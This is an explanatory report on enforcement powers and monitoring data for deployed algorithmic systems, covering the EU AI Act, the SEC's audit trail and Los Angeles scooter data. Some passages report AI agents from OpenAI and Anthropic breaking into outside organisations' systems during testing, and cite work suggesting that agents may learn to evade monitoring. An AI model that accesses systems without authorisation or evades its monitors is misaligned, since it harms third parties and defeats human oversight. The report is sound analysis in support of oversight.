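# Enforcement powers and monitoring data for overseeing deployed algorithmic systems

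## What oversight bodies do and what they need over a running system

A deployed algorithmic system is software, including artificial intelligence (AI), that is in use and makes or shapes decisions, content or actions affecting people. The category is broad and includes both a program that ranks job applicants and an AI agent that buys stock for a shop. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, covers any system that processes data automatically, from simple statistical models to machine learning.

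The law on such systems refers repeatedly to providers, which develop a system or model and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their own work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the software company that sold it is the provider. A bank that writes its own tool is both. The terms come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's current wording.

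An oversight body is any body whose job is to check these systems from outside the team that runs them. Regulators can usually issue orders that a provider or deployer must obey or face a penalty. Most other oversight bodies advise. A public auditor examines how an agency uses a system and publishes its findings. A legislative committee questions officials and makes recommendations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) mentions one example, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee's call for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system. Some review boards have a mandate to veto a system, but many can only make recommendations.

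The AI Act gives some bodies the power to issue orders and others an advisory role. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, can give orders, as can the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Board (one representative per member state) and the advisory forum (industry, civil society and academia) give advice. So does the Scientific Panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The AI Office then decides whether to investigate. Equality authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights have slightly more power than the advisory bodies. They can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority and ask it to organise a technical test, but the Act leaves it to that authority to order corrective action.

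### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act bans a short list of practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed the timetable and how enforcement is divided.

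The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, and most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. National authorities supervise the other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So the AI Office normally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the model, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that another firm builds on the same model. If that authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

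Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce them by demanding information and access to a model, requiring providers to reduce risks, imposing fines, and having a model restricted or withdrawn. The European Commission's help desk for the Act describes technical dialogue with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue falls short.

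The high-risk duties apply later, from 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act applies to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk duties ever applying to it.

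### Five steps from evidence to effect

An oversight body changes what a running system does by way of five steps:

1. Observe: obtain monitoring data, meaning information from the system in use that shows what it does and with what effect.
2. Assess: compare the behaviour with a legal or technical standard.
3. Decide: have someone with authority adopt a measure.
4. Act: get the provider or deployer to carry the measure out.
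5. Verify: check, with fresh data, that the behaviour has changed.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so strength at one cannot make up for a gap at another. Real cases show gaps at most of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. This was a failure to observe, and a regulator cannot use its power to issue orders in response to an event nobody has reported. Assessment fails because auditors lack commonly agreed standards, without which the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that an audit can offer advice but no assurance.

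The decision step fails when a matter falls outside the oversight body's mandate. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, could examine whether the platform X had dealt with the risk of users encountering illegal AI-generated images, but Reed and colleagues recount that its powers did not extend to the making of such images by the standalone Grok service. Later steps can fail too. People whom the four UK regulators consulted said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no route to redress. Verification is the easiest step to leave out. The AI Act requires an operator under an AI Office non-compliance decision to describe the measures it has taken, but that description comes from the party under investigation, and only new monitoring data can confirm it.

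### Power on paper and power in use

A formal power is one that a law or mandate gives an oversight body, while a practical power is one that the body can use in time and with effect. The difference became visible almost as soon as the AI Office received its powers over general-purpose models.

Oversight bodies need staff, among other things. Days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. The national tier looks weaker still. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, a step due in August 2025, according to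 a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. Headcounts are an imperfect measure, though, since some powers need few staff. Requesting information takes far fewer people than evaluating a frontier model, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

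The other part is legal reach, which the Hugging Face case also bears on. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. However, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports lawyers' view that this exemption puts the labs' testing out of reach. The same clause does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not settle whether a model that escapes from a test environment into another company's servers is still "in testing",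 so the AI Office cannot yet be sure how far its power extends.

### Why approval before release is not enough

Checks before release catch only the faults that are present and visible during testing, so they miss many faults in most deployed algorithmic systems. A regulator could in principle do all its checking at this stage, as it largely does for self-driving vehicles, where the law relies on testing and certification.

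Providers keep changing their systems, but the AI Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system can also behave differently without any update, because the people and data around it differ. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. The second, with better models and better oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's own offices and would have passed a test there, but it then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Drawing on cases like this, the paper argues that the AI Act rests on assumptions that do not hold for agents: that a system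 has clear bounds at deployment, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each duty has an obvious owner.

Late discovery of bias does more harm when a scoring rule is at fault than when one official is, because the rule affects every case it scores. The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, causing them serious and lasting harm.

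Regulators generally know less about the risks of a deployed system than the model's provider or the firm deploying it. The provider knows the model's limits but cannot foresee every use, and a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London may face quite different risks from the same model. The deployer knows how it uses the model but may never learn of its limits, because suppliers keep such knowledge confidential or have not noticed the risk themselves. Some risks arise only when components from different firms interact, so nobody knows about them before the system runs.

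### The case against supervision after the event

Reed and colleagues take this furthest. They looked at UK and EU rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and at the AI Act, and concluded that retrospective supervision stops working as a tool for managing risk once AI acts without human approval. (Their vocabulary differs from the Act's: "deployer" in their paper means a firm that adapts a model for a particular use, and "user" means the Act's deployer.)

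They reason that an agent's actions can surprise everyone in the supply chain, because a person sets the goal and the agent picks the means. A supervisor therefore has no reliable list of risks for checking a firm's safeguards in advance. After a breach, the cause is also hard to establish, because the system may not repeat its behaviour and, when asked for reasons, can produce a plausible account with no necessary connection to the truth. Supervisors also generalise from one breach to a rule for the whole industry, but a single breach by an agent offers little insight into whether that agent, or a similar one, will do the same again. Firms also have an incentive to monitor little, because close monitoring builds up evidence against them and limited monitoring lets them plead ignorance.

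They hold that oversight is meaningful only where reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. These correspond roughly to the first four of the five steps; the fifth, verification, has no counterpart. They propose supervising the system while it runs. Human reviewers would have real-time access to logs (automatic, time-stamped records of events), test results and system documentation, clear routes for getting concerns to someone who can act on them, and "possibly" authority to suspend the system. No human team could read that much material, so they expect AI to do most of the supervising. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which recommended that the regulator build such a system. They would also extend the rules that bind AI suppliers' customers to the suppliers themselves.

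This argument rests on legal analysis and technical literature, without a measured comparison of early and late supervision. It is persuasive about prevention but less so about accountability. In the Dutch case, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected that defence, so the tax authority could still be held responsible afterwards despite the automation. The remedy also has problems. Reed and colleagues cite work suggesting that agents may learn to evade monitoring, which would make real-time logs as unreliable as old ones, and a supervisory AI could itself be unpredictable. The hesitation over suspension is more puzzling, because much of the benefit of fast data depends on the power to suspend a system.

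### What each day of delay costs

An invented example makes this plain. Suppose a benefits system develops a fault and wrongly refuses 100 people a day until someone stops it. The total harm is the daily rate multiplied by the days needed to detect the fault, to decide on an order and to comply with it:

harm = daily rate × (days to detect + days to decide + days to comply)

| Invented case, 100 wrongful decisions a day | Detect | Decide | Comply | Total days | Wrongful decisions |
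|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow data, slow powers | 45 | 30 | 15 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Fast data, slow powers | 2 | 30 | 15 | 47 | 4,700 |
| Slow data, fast powers | 45 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Fast data, fast powers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 600 |

Cutting detection time from 45 days to 2 removes less than half the harm, because deciding and complying still take 45 of the remaining 47 days. Speeding up enforcement without speeding up monitoring data reduces harm by about as little. Doing both reduces it by more than 90 per cent.

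The formula is crude because it assumes a constant rate and gives every wrongful decision equal weight, though a refusal reversed within a week does less damage than one that makes a family lose its home. It also assumes that nothing improves until the deployer has fully complied, but the deployer may fix the fault unprompted, or an overseer may limit the system's use during an investigation. Finally, it relies on the deployer's word that it has complied, so unless someone verifies this, the last interval may be longer than recorded.

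Even so, it can be applied to the deadlines in a statute. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that finds a system non-compliant must require correction within at most 15 working days. That is three weeks, or 2,100 wrongful decisions at the invented rate of 100 a day. The AI Office has 30 days to pass on information about a model, which could mean 3,000 wrongful decisions. Where a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In four months the system would make about 12,000 wrongful decisions before anyone had opened a case.

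## The records a running system has to produce

In the hypothetical benefits case, the fault took 45 days to detect with slow data and 2 days with fast data. Much of that gap depends on what the system records while it runs. If it records little, the agency may learn of the fault only when enough refused claimants complain.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a study of record-keeping for algorithmic systems, distinguishes between records about a system and records from a system. Records about a system include design documents, risk assessments and staff manuals, and many of them describe what ought to happen. Records from a system describe what it did. Monitoring data consist mainly of records from the system and reports from staff and affected people.

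| Monitoring data | Question it helps to answer | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What information did the system use, and what did it produce? | Deployer, or the provider if it hosts the system |
| Version and changes | Which software and settings were running, and what changed? | Provider |
| Human overrides | Do staff correct the system or just accept its output? | Deployer |
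| Error and outcome rates by group | Whom does the system refuse, and whom wrongly? | Deployer, if it records the group |
| Complaints and appeals | Which decisions do people dispute, and how often do they win? | Deployer, ombudsman, tribunals |
| Usage | How many people does the system affect, where and for what purpose? | Provider and the company hosting the model |
| Incidents | What harm has occurred? | Whoever notices first, often an outsider |

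Most of these records are hard to interpret on their own. Fifty complaints from 1,000 decisions is a much higher rate than fifty from a million. If caseworkers override 1 per cent of outputs, the system may be very accurate, or the caseworkers may be approving outputs without reading them. The time they spend on each case helps show which. Complaints also undercount errors, because some people never learn that software was used in the decision.

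Error rates are the hardest to obtain because a system's log does not record which refusals were wrong. Someone has to decide cases again, either on appeal or by rechecking a sample.

### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose a woman applies for housing support on 3 March and the system refuses her because it puts her monthly income at €2,400, above a limit of €2,000. She actually earns €1,600. The other €800 was one-off back pay, which the system began to count as regular income after an update on 1 March. To find this out, a reviewer needs roughly the following fields.

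| Field | Entry in this invented case | What the reviewer cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case code | H-20871 | Match the decision to a later appeal |
| Date and time | 3 March, 10:42 | Place the decision before or after the update |
| Inputs and their source | Income €2,400, from payroll data | Find the wrong figure |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, limit €2,000 | Run the case again |
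| Output and reason | Refuse, income above limit | Compare the decision with the benefit rules |
| Human step | Caseworker 117 approved after 9 seconds | Judge whether anyone checked |
| Notice | Letter sent 4 March | Know whether she heard of her right to appeal |
| Later events | Appeal 20 March, reversed 2 May | Learn that the refusal was wrong |

The reviewer can use these fields to run the case through both versions. Version 4.1 puts her income at €1,600 and grants the claim, and version 4.2 refuses it, so the update is the likely cause. This works for software that always gives the same output for the same input. A system built on a language model may give a different output the second time, so the agency also has to store the original output and any documents the model used.

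### Seeing the pattern across thousands

Suppose the system decides 100,000 cases in a 30-day month and normally refuses 20 per cent of them. The update adds 100 wrongful refusals a day, or 3,000 a month, all among people with irregular earnings.

| Claimants | Cases a month | Refused before update | Refused after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 5,000 (50%) |
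| Regular earnings | 90,000 | 18,000 (20%) | 18,000 (20%) |
| All | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 23,000 (23%) |

To see whether outcomes for one group changed after an update, an analyst needs the date, system version, outcome and earnings type of every case in a consistent format, but no names. If the rate of an outcome rises from 20 to 50 per cent in one group, starting on the day of an update, that is much harder to explain away than a rise from 20 to 23 per cent, which a manager might attribute to the season.

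*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of human oversight. Real-time oversight halts or corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks for trends, often in aggregate data over days or weeks, and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

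Before the refusal letter goes out, real-time oversight needs details of the case, such as the inputs, the system's confidence and an alert if the output breaks a rule. Systemic oversight can tolerate some delay but needs complete and comparable data. A caseworker who sees the payslip beside the €2,400 can stop one refusal, but she can't tell that refusals in that group have more than doubled. The analyst can see the rise, but too late for those already refused. An oversight body outside the agency will mostly be in the analyst's position.

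The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities, for example between two overseers of a hiring system. They did not measure whether it reduces harm.

Comparing groups puts people's privacy at risk. A benefits agency already knows its claimants' earnings, but it may not know their ethnicity or disability, and collecting those details creates a sensitive new record. The 2026 amending law, published in the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. They may do so only if they cannot do the check with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must also apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), not share the data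 with other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The amendment extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems but expressly creates no duty to look for bias. An agency may therefore choose whether to check its refusals by ethnicity.

### Who in the supply chain holds what

The benefits agency holds only part of the evidence if it bought the system. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort post-deployment information into three types according to who can supply it:

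- Integration and model usage: which firms build on a model, and how heavily each sector or region uses it. The model's host, meaning the company that runs it on its servers, usually has this.
- Application usage: what people do with the finished product, including its logs. The application's developer usually has this.
- Incidents and impacts: what goes wrong and how society changes. Observation from outside, such as surveys of affected people, usually gives a better picture than company records.

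If a benefits tool runs on a language model, the company hosting the model can count the requests but may not know that they concern housing support. The software firm knows which version was running, and the agency knows the claimants and their appeals. An advice charity may be the first to hear of an eviction. To connect the eviction to a software update, they must all record the same identifier, or at least a version number and a date.

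Stein and colleagues argue that governments should make these connections, because commercial confidentiality gives firms little reason to do so. The connections are harder to make for openly released models, since anyone with suitable hardware can run one and there may be no large host to ask.

Collecting the data can also distort them. Counts of declined requests and closed accounts indicate how much misuse a provider finds, but requiring providers to report these counts may reward those that search less hard. Users who agree to share anonymised chat logs know that someone may read them, which biases the sample.

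The case for this programme relies largely on analogy with transport and healthcare. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. They also cite research finding that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective action follows. Both findings suggest that data help when an institution exists to act on them.

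The AI Act was already law when they wrote, and they counted its monitoring and incident duties as a start. After the 2026 amendments it still covers the three types unevenly:

- For incidents, providers must report serious cases to an authority.
- Application logs stay with the provider and deployer, and an authority can ask for them.
- For integration, public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. The logging and monitoring duties do not require model hosts to report usage by sector or region.

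### What the AI Act requires

A system that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits is high-risk under the Act. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text contains five relevant record-keeping duties.

| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | Make the system able to log events automatically | System's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation | 10 years from release |
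| 19 | Provider | Keep logs under its control | As long as the purpose requires, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use and keep logs under its control | Same as Article 19 for logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | System's lifetime |

Article 12 gives little detail on what the log must contain. It requires the log to record events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, it does not mention input values, reasons or the caseworker's name. Technical standards could add the missing detail, but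 lawmakers cited their late arrival as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

A dispute can outlast the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer retention, the agency could delete the log of the 3 March refusal in early September, and a tribunal hearing the case in October would have no log to examine. If a national authority waits the full four months to hear whether the AI Office will take a case, two-thirds of the minimum period will have passed.

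The 2026 amendments help in part by letting the AI Office order companies to retain data on the systems it supervises. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. Technical documentation is kept much longer than the minimum retention period for logs, so after nine years an authority could still read how the benefits system was supposed to work but find no record of what it did.

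Article 72 requires the provider to look for problems, not just store logs. Its monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the provider depends on its customers for some of this data, since Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". The software firm could therefore have a well-documented monitoring system and never learn how many of the agency's refusals were reversed on appeal. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data.

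### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties in Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 start in December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits. The amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Article 72 is in a different chapter, which kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, therefore treats the monitoring duty as in force for AI in products such as medical devices. The original Act had set August 2027 for these products, so the amendments brought monitoring forward by a year.

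On a literal reading, the monitoring duty in Article 72 has begun but seems to bind almost no providers today. The article requires providers to check continuing compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has also been postponed. Systems already on the market are largely exempt.

According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the exemption for existing systems applies to a system's type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Even with the August 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems, a benefits agency that installs a tool in December 2026 and does not change its design could use it for more than three and a half years before the Act's logging duties apply. Data protection law already requires some records of how organisations process personal data, but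 these may be much less detailed than a log of each decision.

The monitoring plan also no longer has a compulsory format. Article 72 originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendments removed that power and instead require the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for listed uses.

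The lawmakers' stated reason was to let each provider fit monitoring to its own organisation. This has some merit, because a credit-scoring tool and a medical scanner fail in different ways. But it also makes monitoring plans harder to compare, since an authority that supervises ten hiring tools may receive ten plans with ten definitions of an error. Sector-specific templates would have accommodated much of the variation between systems while keeping plans within each sector comparable.

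### How record-keeping changes behaviour

More logging also has drawbacks. Chappidi and colleagues describe an effect called accountability capture, which they adapt from a 1990s theory of how computers reshape work. To record an activity, an organisation must divide it into units that a computer can store, and people then adjust their behaviour to those units. When employers recorded office attendance by badge, some staff took to "coffee badging", or badging in briefly and leaving. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

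The form used to record evidence about an algorithm can distort that evidence. If a benefits agency's override form offers caseworkers five reasons, the data will contain only those five, whatever they were thinking. An auditor may then mistake the recorded reasons for an account of how caseworkers decide.

The paper also reports a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Most of their organisations (87 per cent) kept automatic records, but only 9 per cent of respondents reported records on people affected by the system's outcomes, while 41 per cent reported records on users. Forty-seven per cent said the records were used to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit.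 But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was for the better.

These figures come from an online panel whose members described their own employers and mostly had five years' experience or less. They are good evidence that evasion and staff surveillance happen, but weak evidence of how common either is in a benefits agency or a bank.

Logs are also a security risk. The benefits log would hold thousands of people's incomes and household details, and the logging software can have vulnerabilities, such as the one found in the widely used tool Log4j in 2021. Organisations unsure what a regulator will ask for tend to collect too much, which conflicts with the data protection principles of recording only what is needed for a purpose and keeping it only as long as necessary.

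Aggregation, pseudonymisation and limited retention reduce these risks but somewhat weaken oversight. Monthly refusal rates by group can reveal a trend without naming anyone, but nobody can use them to reconstruct a single refusal or check that the agency calculated the rates correctly. Pseudonymised records still link a decision to its appeal, but someone who knows the claimant may recognise her.

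Deleting records early limits the damage from a leak but can destroy evidence of bias. Chappidi and colleagues cite a face recognition system used by South Wales Police, where deleting images of people it had not recognised, to protect privacy, later hindered an assessment of the system's fairness.

The benefits agency could combine the three methods. It could keep the full record, under a code, until the time for appeal has passed and any appeal has ended. It could then delete the identifying details and keep the date, version, outcome and group for several years to preserve the trend data. Staff need protection too, and Chappidi and colleagues suggest rules against using such records for worker surveillance. Without such a rule, a caseworker who expects overrides to count against her has a reason to approve the system's refusals, and the override rate stops being a useful measure of the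 system's errors.

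## How monitoring data reach an overseer and how quickly

In the benefits case, the agency and its software supplier hold most of the records that would expose the wrongful refusals. An oversight body outside them can get such records by four routes:

- A periodic report summarises a past period, usually a quarter or a year.
- A scheduled bulk transfer delivers individual records in batches, for example every night or every month.
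- A standing feed sends records as events happen, or within minutes or hours, without a new request each time.
- A direct query involves no sending at all. The overseer's staff log in to the operator's own system and search it.

| Route | What the overseer gets | Typical delay | Who reads it | What the overseer can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report | Totals and explanations | Months | Policy staff | Ask questions or open an inquiry |
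| Scheduled bulk transfer | Records of single events | Days to weeks | Analysts with software | Find patterns and reconstruct cases |
| Standing feed | Single events or running totals | Seconds to hours | Alert software, then duty staff | Contact the operator, or step in if it has the power |
| Direct query | Whatever the search returns | None beyond the system's own | Inspectors | Follow a lead at once and copy the evidence |

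With reports and bulk transfers, an event has to wait for the period to end and then for someone to prepare the data:

average age on arrival = half the reporting interval + preparation time

An annual report published three months after the year ends describes events that are nine months old on average. In the benefits case, where the faulty update of 1 March caused 100 wrongful refusals a day, a report published on 31 March the next year would arrive after 39,500 wrongful refusals. If the agency instead sent all its March records on 5 April, they would arrive after 3,500. After roughly 300 wrongful refusals, analysts reading nightly batches with a two-day delay would see that refusals among people with irregular earnings had jumped from about 67 a day to 167. A live feed could save at most another two or three days.

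Besides being out of date, static reports don't let outsiders evaluate some digital systems, because the inputs and outputs of those systems change constantly, as Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*.

### Securities trading: complete records, days later

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Some fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, took months to work out what had happened, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

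Before the Consolidated Audit Trail, the SEC relied largely on asking brokers for records. Its request system, the "electronic blue sheets", is still running but covers only completed trades. It leaves out cancelled orders, the main evidence of spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price and then cancels them. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the audit trail as a single database. They finished it in July 2024.

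Exchanges and brokers now report every order in US-listed shares and options, from its receipt through any rerouting, change or cancellation to the trade itself. Each firm labels its own part of the order's journey, and the database operator joins the labels so that a regulator can follow one order across firms. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the timetable:

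| Deadline (US Eastern Time) | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 day after the trade, 8 a.m. | Firms report their data |
| 1 day after, noon | The database operator tells firms about errors |
| 2 days after, 8 a.m. | Regulators can read the raw data |
| 3 days after, 8 a.m. | Firms send corrections |
| 6 days after, 8 a.m. | Regulators can read corrected and linked data |

This is a scheduled bulk transfer, so another flash crash would be over before the first record arrived. The law firm Katten reports that the consortium running the database calls it a historical audit trail, not a real-time system. It should let the SEC reconstruct a crash in days instead of months, and it already helps to build cases. Better Markets lists three sets of charges for which the SEC credited the database. In one, the SEC accused a Florida trader of making more than $380,000 by spoofing, sometimes through accounts at several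 brokers or in other people's names. No single broker would have seen the whole pattern. In another, the SEC alleged that an asset manager's employee tipped off an associate about large forthcoming trades, and that the two made at least $47 million.

These examples come from the SEC's own announcements, so they do not show how many of the cases the agency could have built by the older method. They do suggest that investigators needed complete, linked data. A six-day wait for the final data matters little in a case that takes months to prepare.

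Under the plan approved in 2016, the database was expected to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, but some of them reduce what regulators can see. The operators may now delete data after three years, although, as Better Markets notes, the SEC generally has five years to bring a fraud case.

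The database also no longer holds customers' names. It gives each customer a code, so an analyst can use the bulk-transferred data to follow one person's trading across brokers and look for patterns. To identify that person, the regulator has to send a separate request to a broker.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database and fund it with money approved by Congress. Firms would send largely the same data as before. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations would lose their role in governing the database, and that firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Accurate clocks are needed to put orders from different firms in sequence. Comments close on 25 January 2027. Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026) reports that the plan would cut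 annual costs by more than $100 million. Much of that saving may already have happened, since the budget had fallen by $92 million before the proposal.

### Scooters in Los Angeles: a live feed and a refusal

Rental companies began leaving electric scooters on Los Angeles pavements in 2017. The next year, the city required companies, as a condition of their permits, to send data through the Mobility Data Specification, a software interface developed by its Department of Transportation (LADOT). Companies had to report in real time where and when each ride started and ended, and send the route within 24 hours. The data did not include riders' names. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that eight companies had about 32,000 scooters and bikes, which made about a million trips a month.

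*Dockless Bike/Scooter Share Pilot Program Update* (Reynolds, 2020), a report to the council by LADOT's head, describes how the city used the data. Staff used the feed and complaints from the city's 311 line to check whether companies followed the permit rules. The first year's evaluation found that lower fees and larger fleet limits had not led companies to serve disadvantaged areas properly. LADOT therefore proposed requiring any company that wanted to operate in Venice, a popular beach district, to place 5 per cent of its fleet in designated underserved zones.

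Monthly totals would have supported that finding just as well as live data. Live data are more useful when a scooter is blocking a wheelchair ramp, because the company can move it within hours if someone reports it.

Uber, which owned the Jump scooter brand, objected from the start. In its comments on the city's draft privacy principles, published by LADOT (2019), Uber asked the city to treat trip data as personal information, adopt a specific standard for aggregating them, and strictly limit police access. LADOT did not change the draft on any of these points. Uber told LAist that it had never fully complied with the data rule, and it sued the city in October 2019 (Brasuell, 2019).

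The city suspended Jump's permit, but customers could still rent the scooters while Uber appealed. In February 2020 a hearing officer upheld the suspension. He found that Uber had offered no evidence that anyone had used the data to identify riders, but Smart Cities Dive reports that he also saw flaws in the city's argument. Uber said it would appeal again, and told KTLA that aggregated data could give the city a nearly real-time picture while protecting riders. Jump left Los Angeles that spring, shortly after receiving a six-month permit extension. Despite the city's clear rule and severe sanction, one of its eight operators ran for most of a year without supplying the full data.

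A rider, Justin Sanchez, then challenged the programme under the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. His lawyers included the ACLU of Northern California, whose case page, *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)*, explains that a trip record without a name can still identify someone because the trip may begin at a home and end at a therapist's office. His complaint cited research in which two randomly chosen points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out half the people in a dataset.

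A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (Hurwitz, 2022). Under US case law, people generally lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give a company, and Sanchez chose to share his location each time he rented a scooter. The court distinguished scooters from mobile phones, which follow one owner almost continuously, because a scooter usually passes to a new rider after each trip. It also refused to treat data collection as a search merely because someone might later combine the data with other information. *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case* (Albert, 2021) describes a brief in which privacy and planning experts had disputed that the data were anonymous.

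The ruling settles that the city may collect the data under that part of US law, but not whether the city needs so much. To clear a ramp, staff need a parked scooter's position, not a record of anyone's ride. Even if the city collected only parking positions, the scooter's identifier would have to change between rentals, because two successive positions under one identifier reveal a trip. Uber's aggregated data could have shown whether a fleet was too large, but not which scooter was in the way.

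More than 90 cities were using the specification by 2020. In Los Angeles, the market has shrunk, and the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer (2026) expects only four companies to apply for permits in 2026–27. Even if the city raised the permit fee from $20,000 to $150,000, the fees would recover only about a fifth of the programme's cost. That implies the programme costs around $3 million a year, including staff, enforcement and the data contract.

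### Searching an intelligence agency's own systems

Bulk transfers and feeds both create a second copy of the data, which would be a serious security risk for an intelligence service's files. Some oversight bodies search the originals instead. In the Netherlands, the review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) has a legal right to directly access the data the services process. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 also lets the committee order a service to stop certain cyber operations.

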